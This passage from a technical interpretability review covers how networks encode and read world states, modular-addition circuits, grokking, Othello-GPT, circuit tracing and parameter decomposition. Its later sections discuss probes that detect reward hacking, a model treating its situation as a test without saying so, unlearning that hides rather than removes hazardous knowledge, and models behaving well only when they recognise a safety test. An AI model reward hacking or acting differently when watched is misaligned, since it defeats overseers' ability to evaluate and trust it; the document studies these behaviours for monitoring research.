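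Training a network on the state and on prediction together changes the readout as well as the representation. The state objective gives no gradient to layers after the point where it applies, but the prediction loss keeps training those layers to suit the new activations. In a recurrent network such as Zahorodnii's, encoding and readout are even harder to separate, because the same weights that build the hidden state at one step read it at the next. A lower final loss may therefore come from better encoding, better use of the encoding, or both.

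State labels can also give the network information it would not otherwise have. One of Allchin's experiments separates the effect of this information from that of the added objective. For k = 5, the agent received an extra symbol at each step that revealed the true state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. Agents that only saw these symbols earned 0.90 of the best reward, compared with 0.93 for agents that also had to predict them, so the prediction objective added little beyond the information. It helped more on sequences longer than those in training, where it raised reward from 0.61 to 0.80.

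Another control keeps the extra objective but gives it wrong targets. Todd and colleagues did this in the month task and accuracy fell, so the gain there depended on correct targets. In the line-breaking task, an ideal helix placed in random directions still reduced the error from 13.5 to 10.6 characters, nearly half the full improvement. The targets there were still correct character counts, so the result shows that the count was useful even when training put it in arbitrary directions.

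### Agents trained on wrong predictions

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests a popular way of training agents by using wrong prediction targets. In this method, a language model reads what has happened so far and an action, predicts in writing what it will observe next, and earns a reward for a close match. Developers expect that learning to predict the environment will also teach the model to act in it.

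In the audit, researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5 7B on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They rewarded the first version for matching the true next observation. They gave the second a wrong target, a real observation from a different moment, and rewarded the third at random. Another language model judged the accuracy of the written predictions, and the researchers measured how often each version completed its tasks.

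| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success within 64 attempts | Success in one attempt, without a list of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% |
| Wrong observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% |

Training on wrong targets instead of true ones more than halved the accuracy of the model's predictions, but its success rate in a single attempt fell by less than 3 percentage points. The model kept about 89% of the improvement over the untrained model. When the game did not list the possible actions, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three.

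Training changed the models in ways that did not depend on correct predictions. They compared possible actions more often and spent about 2% to 3% of their steps repeating the same cycle of observations and actions, compared with 25% before training. In a second game, ScienceWorld, models trained on true targets made correct predictions 71.7% of the time, and those trained on wrong targets 10.1%. The success rate in a single attempt was 1.65% with true targets, 1.14% with wrong targets and 0.73% without training. True targets produced the larger gain, but all three rates are very low.

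Che and colleagues audited what the models wrote and did not probe their activations, so a model that learned to write a wrong observation may still have encoded the room correctly. They cite a Rubik's cube study by Gupta and colleagues that did examine internal states. In that study, training a model to predict the true state of the cube made that state easier to decode, and models with more accurate probes gained more from later reinforcement learning. That relationship is a correlation, and the training that improved the encoding could also have improved the circuits that use it.

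## The circuits that build and read world representations

Researchers can see what the circuits themselves contribute by working out, step by step, how a trained network computes its answers. They have done this most fully for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 4 = 2.

### Multiplying points on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping around at 113. The network places the numbers on circles, as language models do in month arithmetic. If there are p numbers, the position of the number a is:

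(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. On a 12-hour dial with k = 1, each hour is 30°.

The "clock" algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles. It never needs the angles themselves, because multiplying the coordinates gives the same result:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On the 12-hour dial, 1 is at 30° and 7 is at 210°. The formulas give the point (−0.5, −0.87), which is at 240°, or 8 o'clock. The network's final weights then give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct total.

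A single circle gives each of the 113 numbers its own point, but that isn't enough for a low loss. The correct answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998, so the network would need very large weights to separate them. Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds up the scores from five circles with different frequencies. The correct answer scores highest on all five, while a wrong answer that scores nearly as high on one circle scores lower on others.

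Two tests support this account. Replacing the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ nats. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's activations that encode the sines and cosines of the total raised the loss to 5.27 nats, worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers (4.73 nats). The vectors for the input numbers also contain a sixth circle, which later parts of the network hardly use.

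### Averaging the points instead

The same circles can support a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some of them they fixed the attention weights, so that attention could only add the vectors for the two numbers and not multiply them. These networks used what the researchers call the "pizza" algorithm, which starts from the average of the two points:

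average = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The total determines the line through the centre on which the average lies. On the 12-hour dial, the average of 3 and 5 points towards 4 o'clock, and the average of 9 and 11 points towards 10 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 8, and 4 and 10 are at opposite ends of the same line. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices of the circle, hence the name. To get from the line to the total, the network has to double the angle, which it can do approximately with absolute values:

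|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Absolute values are easy for a network to compute, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The resulting score for each answer c is the clock's score multiplied by the length of the average:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the dial, so their average is at the centre and has a length of zero. Every answer then gets a score of zero, so this circle doesn't favour any answer. The average of 2 and 8 is also at the centre, although their total is 10 rather than 8, so no later computation could recover the total from the average alone. The clock algorithm gets the right answer because it uses the two separate points.

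With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but for the pairs closest to opposite, the average has a length of only about 0.03. The network makes up for this by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and for some differences between the two numbers it was zero. With three circles, it was 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and even with one, its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the numbers. Both complete networks were 100% accurate, so the different errors on individual circles could not be detected from their accuracy.

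Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn it instead of the pizza algorithm. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, while others used lines or three-dimensional curves.

### Are they really different algorithms?

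In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the division into clocks and pizzas. They examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found that, in both, the inputs to the MLP neurons lay almost entirely on the flat disc that averaging produces. They found much the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

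A different arrangement appears in networks that receive the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together. The neurons' inputs preserve both points on the circle, which takes four coordinates instead of two, so numbers opposite each other on the circle don't cancel out.

The two original types of network still differ in some ways. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention also respond directly to the total, as in the clock algorithm. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures also differs between the two types on average, though it cannot classify every network.

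The answer also depends on how much detail one includes when describing an algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the clock and pizza algorithms and simple MLPs as versions of one general method. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and only the correct answer fits every frequency. This resembles identifying a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13.

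The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. By their formula, when there are 113 possible answers, six random frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance that the correct answer beats every other by more than 20% of its score. For 10,000 answers, eleven are enough. The networks all share an algorithm at this level of description, but the details it omits, such as whether opposite points cancel, determine which inputs each circle gets wrong and how many circles the network needs for a low loss.

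### A working circuit with a high test loss

Nanda and colleagues also studied how the circuit develops during training. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but began to answer unseen pairs correctly only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

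The researchers tracked the circuit's progress with two losses, each computed from filtered output scores. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the parts of the scores that come from the five final frequencies are kept. Excluded loss is its error on the training pairs when those parts are removed, which shows how well the network does without the general circuit.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
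|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle phase, the network's answers to training pairs come to depend on the five frequencies, but its loss on unseen pairs barely changes. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to "noise" from the memorised solution. To see how this could work, suppose there are only two possible answers and the general circuit scores the correct one 5 points higher. The general circuit alone would produce a loss of 0.007 nats. If the memorised solution adds 8 points to the wrong answer, the loss rises to 3.05 nats, even though the general circuit is unchanged.

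The final drop in test loss came as weight decay removed the memorised solution. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours the general circuit, which performs the same task with smaller ones. The general circuit was also improving, since restricted loss was still falling, so the removal of memorised components explains only part of the drop. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not generalise on this task. With enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared.

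These results date from 2023, and later studies broadly support them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes grokking as a change from a memorised solution to a general one that has been forming gradually. It notes that researchers usually define measures of this change from the finished circuit and apply them to earlier stages of training, so the measures explain the change better than they predict it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also divides grokking in two-layer networks into three stages, and finds that weight decay removes frequencies the final solution does not use.

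*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives an example of an algorithm that is present in a network but ineffective. The researchers trained networks on data with so many wrong labels that the networks could not generalise, and some reached only 0.40% accuracy. Their weights still contained the right relationships between the waves for the two inputs and the output. When the researchers extracted these relationships and built idealised networks from them, accuracy rose to 95.8%.

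Representations and readouts can also improve at different speeds. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) measured the two separately and found that in grokking, the representation improves steadily from early in training, but more slowly than the readout adjusts to it. In the language model Pythia-1B, the readout lagged behind the representation, so which of the two limits how much the loss falls can vary between tasks.

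### Many narrow rules in Othello

A 2024 post by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, describes Othello-GPT's circuits as more like a long list of rules than a formula. Singh and colleagues recount that some of these rules help build the network's representation of the board. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. This rule can be wrong, since the move to A4 might have trapped discs in a different direction. Other parts of the network that track flipped discs do not appear to follow such rules.

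Lin and colleagues found neurons in layers 4 to 6 of Othello-GPT that read the board and detect patterns that make a particular move legal. For example, a player can move to C1 if it is empty, D2 holds an opponent's disc and E3 holds one of the player's own. There are 960 such patterns across all playable squares, directions and numbers of trapped discs. A single MLP layer has 2,048 neurons, enough for each pattern to have its own.

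Singh and colleagues tested how much of the network fits this description. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict how active the neuron would be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Trees given the network's own encoding of the board, recovered with probes, did about as well as trees given the true board, as one would expect if the neurons read the encoded board.

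The trees were limited to four checks in a row, which probably lowered this share. Determining whether a move traps three discs takes five checks, one for each square involved. Some of the other neurons may follow longer rules, and others may be interpretable only as part of a group.

The researchers then replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons, especially those in layers 5 and 6, sharply reduced performance. Layers 0 to 4 run before these neurons, so the board those layers encode stays the same while the predictions get much worse.

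In a more precise test, the researchers removed, for each square, only the neurons that detect one pattern that makes a move there legal. They compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. The table shows how often the move's probability fell below a given share of its original value, for the 48 squares outside the central 16.

| Probability of the move after removal | Legal through the targeted pattern | Legal through another pattern |
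|---|---|---|
| Below 10% of the original | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect is specific to the targeted pattern but far from complete. In about two thirds of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of finding legal moves that their method misses.

The network's representation of the board shows less sign of duplication. When the researchers removed the probe directions for the board after layer 5 and trained new linear probes, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three options. The rules therefore seem to share a single linear encoding of the board after layer 5.

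### One board for several sets of rules

If a network handles the board and the rules in separate parts of its computation, it might use one encoding of the board for several games. Chawla and colleagues tested this by training networks on equal numbers of games from two variants of Othello. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the discs at the two ends of a trapped row change colour. If a move traps three discs, the middle one keeps its colour, so the same moves can produce a different board than in ordinary Othello. In another variant, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear and a player may move next to any of their own discs.

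The networks mostly encoded the board the same way in both games. Editing the board representation in one game worked nearly as well with directions from probes trained on the other game as with directions from its own probes. For ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, the two sets of directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in most layers, where 1 means identical.

The researchers also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled names for the squares. The two sets of probe directions appeared unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After a rotation to align them, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. When the researchers applied a single rotation to the network's activations from an ordinary game, it predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly.

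With a shared encoding, the network needs some way to determine which game it is predicting. Early in a game, the moves so far are often legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The best prediction is then an average of the predictions for each game, weighted by how likely each game is. Suppose the games are equally likely and eight moves are legal in one and ten in the other, with seven in common. Each shared move should get a probability of ½ × 1/8 + ½ × 1/10, or about 0.11, while a move that is legal only in the first game should get about 0.06. A network that used only one of the boards would give some possible moves no probability.

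Chawla and colleagues traced this choice to a small circuit. The MLP in layer 4 (counting from 1) responds almost only to squares whose contents would differ between the two games. A single attention head in layer 5 passes on the result, and that layer's MLP then processes it. Steering this circuit changed which game the network followed. Of the probability on moves legal in only one of the games, the share on ordinary Othello moves rose from 48% to 68% when they steered one way and fell to 1% when they steered the other.

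A related test at layer 5 separates the board representation from its use more clearly. Adding a direction for NoMidFlip made the network favour NoMidFlip moves, but it hardly changed how accurately probes recovered the NoMidFlip board afterwards, even on squares where the two boards differed.

Removing the circuit had a small effect on average. The total probability of legal moves fell from 0.999 to 0.964, which would add about 0.036 nats to the loss if the relative probabilities of the legal moves stayed the same. But the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.0001 to 0.0115, more than a hundredfold. A circuit can therefore control how a network uses its board but have little effect on the average loss, because few predictions depend on it.

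The network did not maintain both boards for every pair of games. Random games of DelFlank soon include a move that ordinary Othello forbids, and of 20 million, only about 19 would still be legal in both after ten moves. In longer sequences that were legal in both, probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Preserving the DelFlank board would hardly ever have improved a prediction, so training did almost nothing to encourage it. Steering towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probes to 77%, but steering in layer 5 had almost no effect on the predicted moves, apparently because the network had already selected ordinary Othello by that layer.

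The study used one network size, one random seed and only equal mixtures of two games, so other mixtures could lead to different arrangements.

### Updating beliefs in parallel

Computing belief states poses a similar problem to computing the state of the Othello board. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, but a one-layer transformer has to process all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, by Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues, shows how small transformers handle this on versions of Mess3, the three-state process whose belief states form a fractal.

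Instead of updating a belief repeatedly, attention adds up a separate correction for each token:

approximate belief = starting belief + sum over tokens of (belief given that token alone − starting belief)

Older tokens carry less information about the current state, so their corrections are smaller. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, each step back multiplies a token's correction by 1 − 3x. For x = 0.15 this factor is 0.55, so a token five steps back has about 5% of the influence of the latest one.

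The approximation is good for short sequences but overestimates the belief in a state when the evidence keeps favouring that state. Suppose x = 0.15 and each state emits its favoured token 60% of the time. The table shows the belief in the state that favours A after a series of As.

| Tokens so far | Exact belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AA | 0.73 | 0.75 |
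| AAA | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| A long run of As | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Under Bayes' rule, another A adds little information once an observer already expects one. The sum counts each A as if it were the only evidence. If each state emitted its favoured token 80% of the time, the sum for a long run would be 1.37, which is too high to be a probability.

The trained networks closely matched this description. Their attention weights shrank with distance at the predicted rate and depended very little on which tokens appeared. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sums rather than the exact beliefs. This match was best when the states' preferences for their tokens were weak or moderate. The MLP then stretched and compressed the fractal into the correct one, though Piotrowski and colleagues have not fully explained what the MLP computes. They also report that in deeper networks, later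 layers refine the result of the first attention layer.

The form of attention can also limit how well the network predicts. When x is greater than 1/3, the process tends to leave its current state, so evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, and a token's correction should change sign with each step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot produce this pattern. Given the same tokens, networks with one head encoded the belief states incompletely and predicted less well than networks with two heads, which can push the belief in opposite directions. The two-head networks came close to both the correct beliefs and the best possible predictions.

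## Whether interpretability should study representations or algorithms

Researchers worked out the circuits for modular addition and Mess3 in small networks that perform a single task. A large language model performs many tasks with the same weights, and no one has explained a whole model in that much detail. Researchers therefore have to divide their limited time between studying what a model's activations encode and studying how the model computes with them.

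### The case for representations

The case for studying representations is partly practical. Researchers can find facts encoded in large models without first working out the circuits that produce them. Many safety questions concern such facts, for example whether a model represents that it is being tested. If a tool can read these facts reliably, developers can use it to detect problems without knowing how the model computed those facts.

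*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies this idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect it in real time.

A probe can find only what a researcher chose in advance to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method without this limit. One copy of a language model turns a vector of activations into a written description, and another copy turns the description back into a vector. Reinforcement learning trains the two copies together so that the reconstructed vector matches the original. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release,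 the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A close match shows that the text contains enough information to rebuild the vector, but individual sentences can still be wrong. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that no one can trace which part of the activations led to a description, and that the model writing it can hallucinate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods. Such checks address the problem well for a few important cases, but they would be hard to do for a monitor that reads every conversation.

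Thane Ruthenis makes a more ambitious argument in the essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023). Ruthenis expects a capable AI system to store its knowledge of the world in a largely separate part, with a consistent format and concepts people would recognise. If researchers could read all of that part, they might not need to decipher the system's goals or its habits of reasoning. They could, for example, define a safe goal for the system using the concepts they had found.

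Evidence from small networks is mixed on whether such a separate part will exist. Othello networks that learn two similar games mostly use one encoding of the board for both, but the recurrent networks in the grid-walk experiment mix the walker's position with other information. Ruthenis's plan also has to connect the concept to the system's behaviour. A goal defined in terms of an encoded concept affects behaviour only if the system's planning uses that concept, which depends on the algorithm.

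### What an encoded fact leaves out

One argument for studying algorithms is that the same representation can lead to different behaviour. A network that represents numbers on a circle can add them by either the clock or the pizza method, and a language model can encode a grid of words without using it to answer a question.

The choice between studying representations and studying algorithms matters for safety when developers try to make models forget dangerous information. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who looked only at the models' answers could conclude that the knowledge was gone. A probe might detect it, but would not show what kept it out of the answers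 or how easily someone could undo the suppression.

Early evidence also suggests that a feature's influence depends on what later layers do with it. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), a series whose results Anthropic presents as preliminary, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour.

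Supporters of monitoring may reply that a monitor can work without explaining how a model uses a fact, as long as the encoded fact reliably accompanies the behaviour. Developers can check this by counting missed cases and false alarms. The reply is strong for situations like those they have tested, but in a new situation the encoded fact may no longer accompany the behaviour. Knowing how the model computes its output would help developers predict when that will happen.

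### Whether features are the units of computation

A second argument for studying algorithms is that checking a model's features may not be enough to make it safe. Some researchers have hoped to find all the features with sparse autoencoders and check each one for danger. This would work only if every variable the model computes with appeared as a direction in its activations, and each direction had a single meaning that people could understand.

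Some of a system's knowledge or goals may not appear as directions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a written rule, from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system tends to behave. A chess program may prefer one move to another because of a very long search, without any internal variable that encodes the reason. Bacteria act in ways that help them reproduce without encoding reproduction as a goal. A complete list of a model's features could similarly omit a goal that its behaviour consistently serves.

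Other variables may be explicit but have no meaning outside the computation. For instance, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter may not correspond to anything in the input or output, so one can understand it only by understanding the program.

Different circuits may also divide up the same activations in different ways. Lucius Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, gives the example of a model that encodes a thousand animals in a space of only fifty dimensions. Each animal has its own direction, but the space also has fifty directions for attributes such as size and furriness. A circuit that stores facts about elephants reads the elephant direction, while a circuit that predicts allergies reads furriness, whatever the animal. The activations can be written as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes:

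activations = sum of (animal strength × animal direction) = sum of (attribute strength × attribute direction)

Each sum equals the full activations, so a description that included both would count everything twice. A sparse autoencoder writes the activations as a single sum, so it must use one set of features or a mix of the two. If it finds animals, the allergy circuit seems to depend on a thousand small connections, and if it finds attributes, the elephant circuit seems to depend on fifty. Bushnaq therefore suggests finding the circuits first and inferring the features from the directions the circuits read from and write to.

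One commenter objected that the attributes are the real units in this example, since an elephant is only a certain combination of them. Bushnaq replied that describing the model in terms of attributes would not make it easier to understand, because it would obscure the circuits that still respond to that particular combination.

A better defence of features is that they can be useful even if they aren't the model's own variables. Suppose a network sorts objects by colour and shape, and a researcher describes it as having separate features for blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. If the network treats all the objects within each category alike, the researcher can test four categories instead of every possible object. The description may still fail on a green egg, because it omits that the network handles colour and shape separately.

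Algorithms can be just as hard to identify. Nanda and colleagues checked every input to the modular addition network and established that its MLP multiplies sines and cosines, but they did not explain how. A later proposal held that the neurons approximate squares, which would let them multiply because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. *Modular Addition Without Black-boxes* then found that they approximate an integral instead. Researchers had correctly described the network's overall method years before they could explain one of its main steps.

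Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as the unit of study as a hypothesis. The studies they review give some support to focusing on algorithms. Separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different individual features, although together these features cover similar parts of the activation space. By contrast, circuit-level algorithms have stayed relatively consistent across training and model sizes, even when different components carry them out.

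### Tracing circuits with transcoders

Circuit tracing tries to turn a list of features into an account of a computation. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate an MLP instead of reconstructing activations at one point. A transcoder receives the MLP's input x and predicts its output through a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once:

activation of a feature = max(0, r · x + b)

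predicted output = sum over features of (activation × w) + a constant

Here r is the direction that a feature reads, w is the direction that it writes to the residual stream, and b is a constant. The direct effect of one feature on a later feature at the same position is then:

effect = activation of the earlier feature × (w of the earlier feature · r of the later feature)

For example, if a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and the dot product of the two directions is 0.5, the Texas feature adds 2 to the later feature's input. Attention can also carry the effect to later positions. The method keeps each head's attention weights fixed at their values from the original run, so it traces what information the heads moved but doesn't explain why they attended to those positions.

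Anthropic researchers applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in two papers from March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their transcoders could write to every later layer. For each prompt, they calculated the effects between active features, added an error term for what the transcoders missed, and removed the features with little influence on the answer. The result was a graph of the computation. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

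Together, the graph and the edit are evidence that the model first identified the state and then used it to find the capital. But the researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also describe a substitute network, which needs error terms to match the original.

By late 2026, some researchers were tracing circuits through models' own neurons, without replacing them with substitute components. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this with the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each neuron they examined, they traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these small circuits by function. Most of the neurons had either one function or one far more important than the others.

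The same idea underlies *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire. Cammarata disputes the view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which was a main reason for developing sparse autoencoders. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and he describes only 2% to 4% as not yet understood. He stresses that these figures are preliminary and depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

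testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies by returning to the original aims of this research, which include explaining unexpected behaviour and predicting it before it occurs. By that standard, it is not enough to describe what neurons do on ordinary text. A neuron with one clear function on familiar inputs might have another on inputs that the researchers did not include.

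### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights instead of its activations. Lee Sharkey, who helped to develop it, explains an early version in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. Activations are the results of computations, while the weights carry the computations out, so Sharkey expects a division of the weights to reveal mechanisms more directly. The method treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and looks for components that add up to it:

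θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ

Many sets of components would satisfy this equation, so the method adds two more requirements. As few components as possible should be needed for any one input, and each component should be simple. A component is simple if its matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one does very little, since it reads the input along one direction v and writes the result along another direction u. If a weight matrix W is the sum of two such parts, its effect on an input x is:

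Wx = u₁(v₁ · x) + u₂(v₂ · x)

When v₂ · x is zero, the second part has no effect on that input and the method can leave it out. All three requirements are necessary. Without the simplicity requirement, for instance, the best solution would be a single component containing the whole network, which would explain nothing.

Training starts from random components. For each input, the method runs the full network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component influenced the output. It then runs the network again with only the most influential components and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original. It also pushes the components to be simple and to add up to the original weights.

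Filan asked Sharkey whether parameter decomposition finds a network's real mechanisms or only a convenient way of dividing it, and Sharkey was undecided. Even when someone has designed a toy network and knows which mechanisms they put in, another division could produce the same outputs, and the best reason to prefer the designer's may be that it is shorter and simpler. Choosing between descriptions may therefore be a problem for parameter decomposition, as it is for sparse autoencoders.

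*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a newer version of the method to a language model. Its components have to preserve the model's behaviour even when an adversary chooses which of the apparently unneeded ones to remove. Suppose that, on some input, one component adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a simpler test that removes both would count them as irrelevant. An adversary would remove only one, which would shift the score by 5.

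Each resulting component carries out a small part of the model's algorithm, and only a small fraction of the components are needed to explain the model's behaviour on any one input. Bushnaq and colleagues then trace how the components interact to produce particular outputs. Unlike the features in a transcoder graph, these components are parts of the model's own weights. The work extends parameter decomposition from toy networks to language models, but does not yet fully explain one.

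### Prediction loss as a test of an explanation

To test a description of a network's activations, researchers can run the network up to a chosen layer, replace the activations there with the description's reconstruction of them, and then run the remaining layers. If the description leaves out something those layers use, prediction loss should rise. The test ignores inert information, because a description can omit it without raising the loss.

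Many papers report the result as the share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with description) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

The "loss with zeros" is the model's loss after its activations are replaced with zeros. This replacement nearly destroys the model's ability to predict, so high scores are easy to obtain. For example, if the loss is 2.0 nats originally, 12.0 with zeros and 2.1 with the description, the description recovers 99% of the loss.

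Comparing the result with a weaker model gives a different impression. As developers train language models with more computing power, loss falls towards a floor, and the excess above the floor shrinks roughly as a power of the compute C:

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

If the floor in the example is 1.7 nats and α is 0.15, the description raises the excess from 0.3 to 0.4 nats. The fraction of the original compute that would produce the higher loss is then:

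(0.3 / 0.4)^(1/0.15) ≈ 0.15

A description that recovers 99% of the loss may therefore leave the model predicting no better than one trained with 15% of the compute.

In 2024, Bushnaq used this kind of comparison to estimate the quality of sparse autoencoders. With one of the best available autoencoders inserted at a single layer, a language model usually predicted only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of its compute. The best result he knew of was about a tenth, for an autoencoder with 16 million features that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. Studying circuits that run through several layers would require several autoencoders, which could raise the loss further. Neel Nanda broadly agreed but noted it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a model. He also thought sparse autoencoders could be useful despite the worse predictions.

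More recent figures for neurons look better. In their November 2026 study, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. With the same made-up values as above, that would still take the loss from 2.0 to about 2.06 nats, which a model trained with roughly 31% of the original compute could match. The true fraction depends on this model's own loss and scaling curve.

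The two results also measure different things. An autoencoder replaces the activations with a reconstruction, whereas Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations unchanged. Their result shows how few activations an explanation would need to cover, rather than how good any explanation is. They tested explanations separately by having a language model predict a neuron's activations from a short written description. For strong activations, these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

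A small rise in loss is necessary for a complete explanation but not sufficient. A list of every neuron's exact activation would not raise the loss, but it would explain nothing. Average loss can also miss mechanisms that matter in only a few situations, such as the circuit that chooses between two versions of Othello. Bushnaq and colleagues use adversarial removals, which are a harder test in one respect, because they search on each input for the combination of missing parts that does the most damage.

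### Where research groups are putting their effort

Several of the largest groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that it expects to be informative about those problems.

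In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example of this approach. A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is in a safety test. Researchers can look for a direction that encodes this recognition, suppress it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This requires intervening on the model, but not knowing its whole algorithm.

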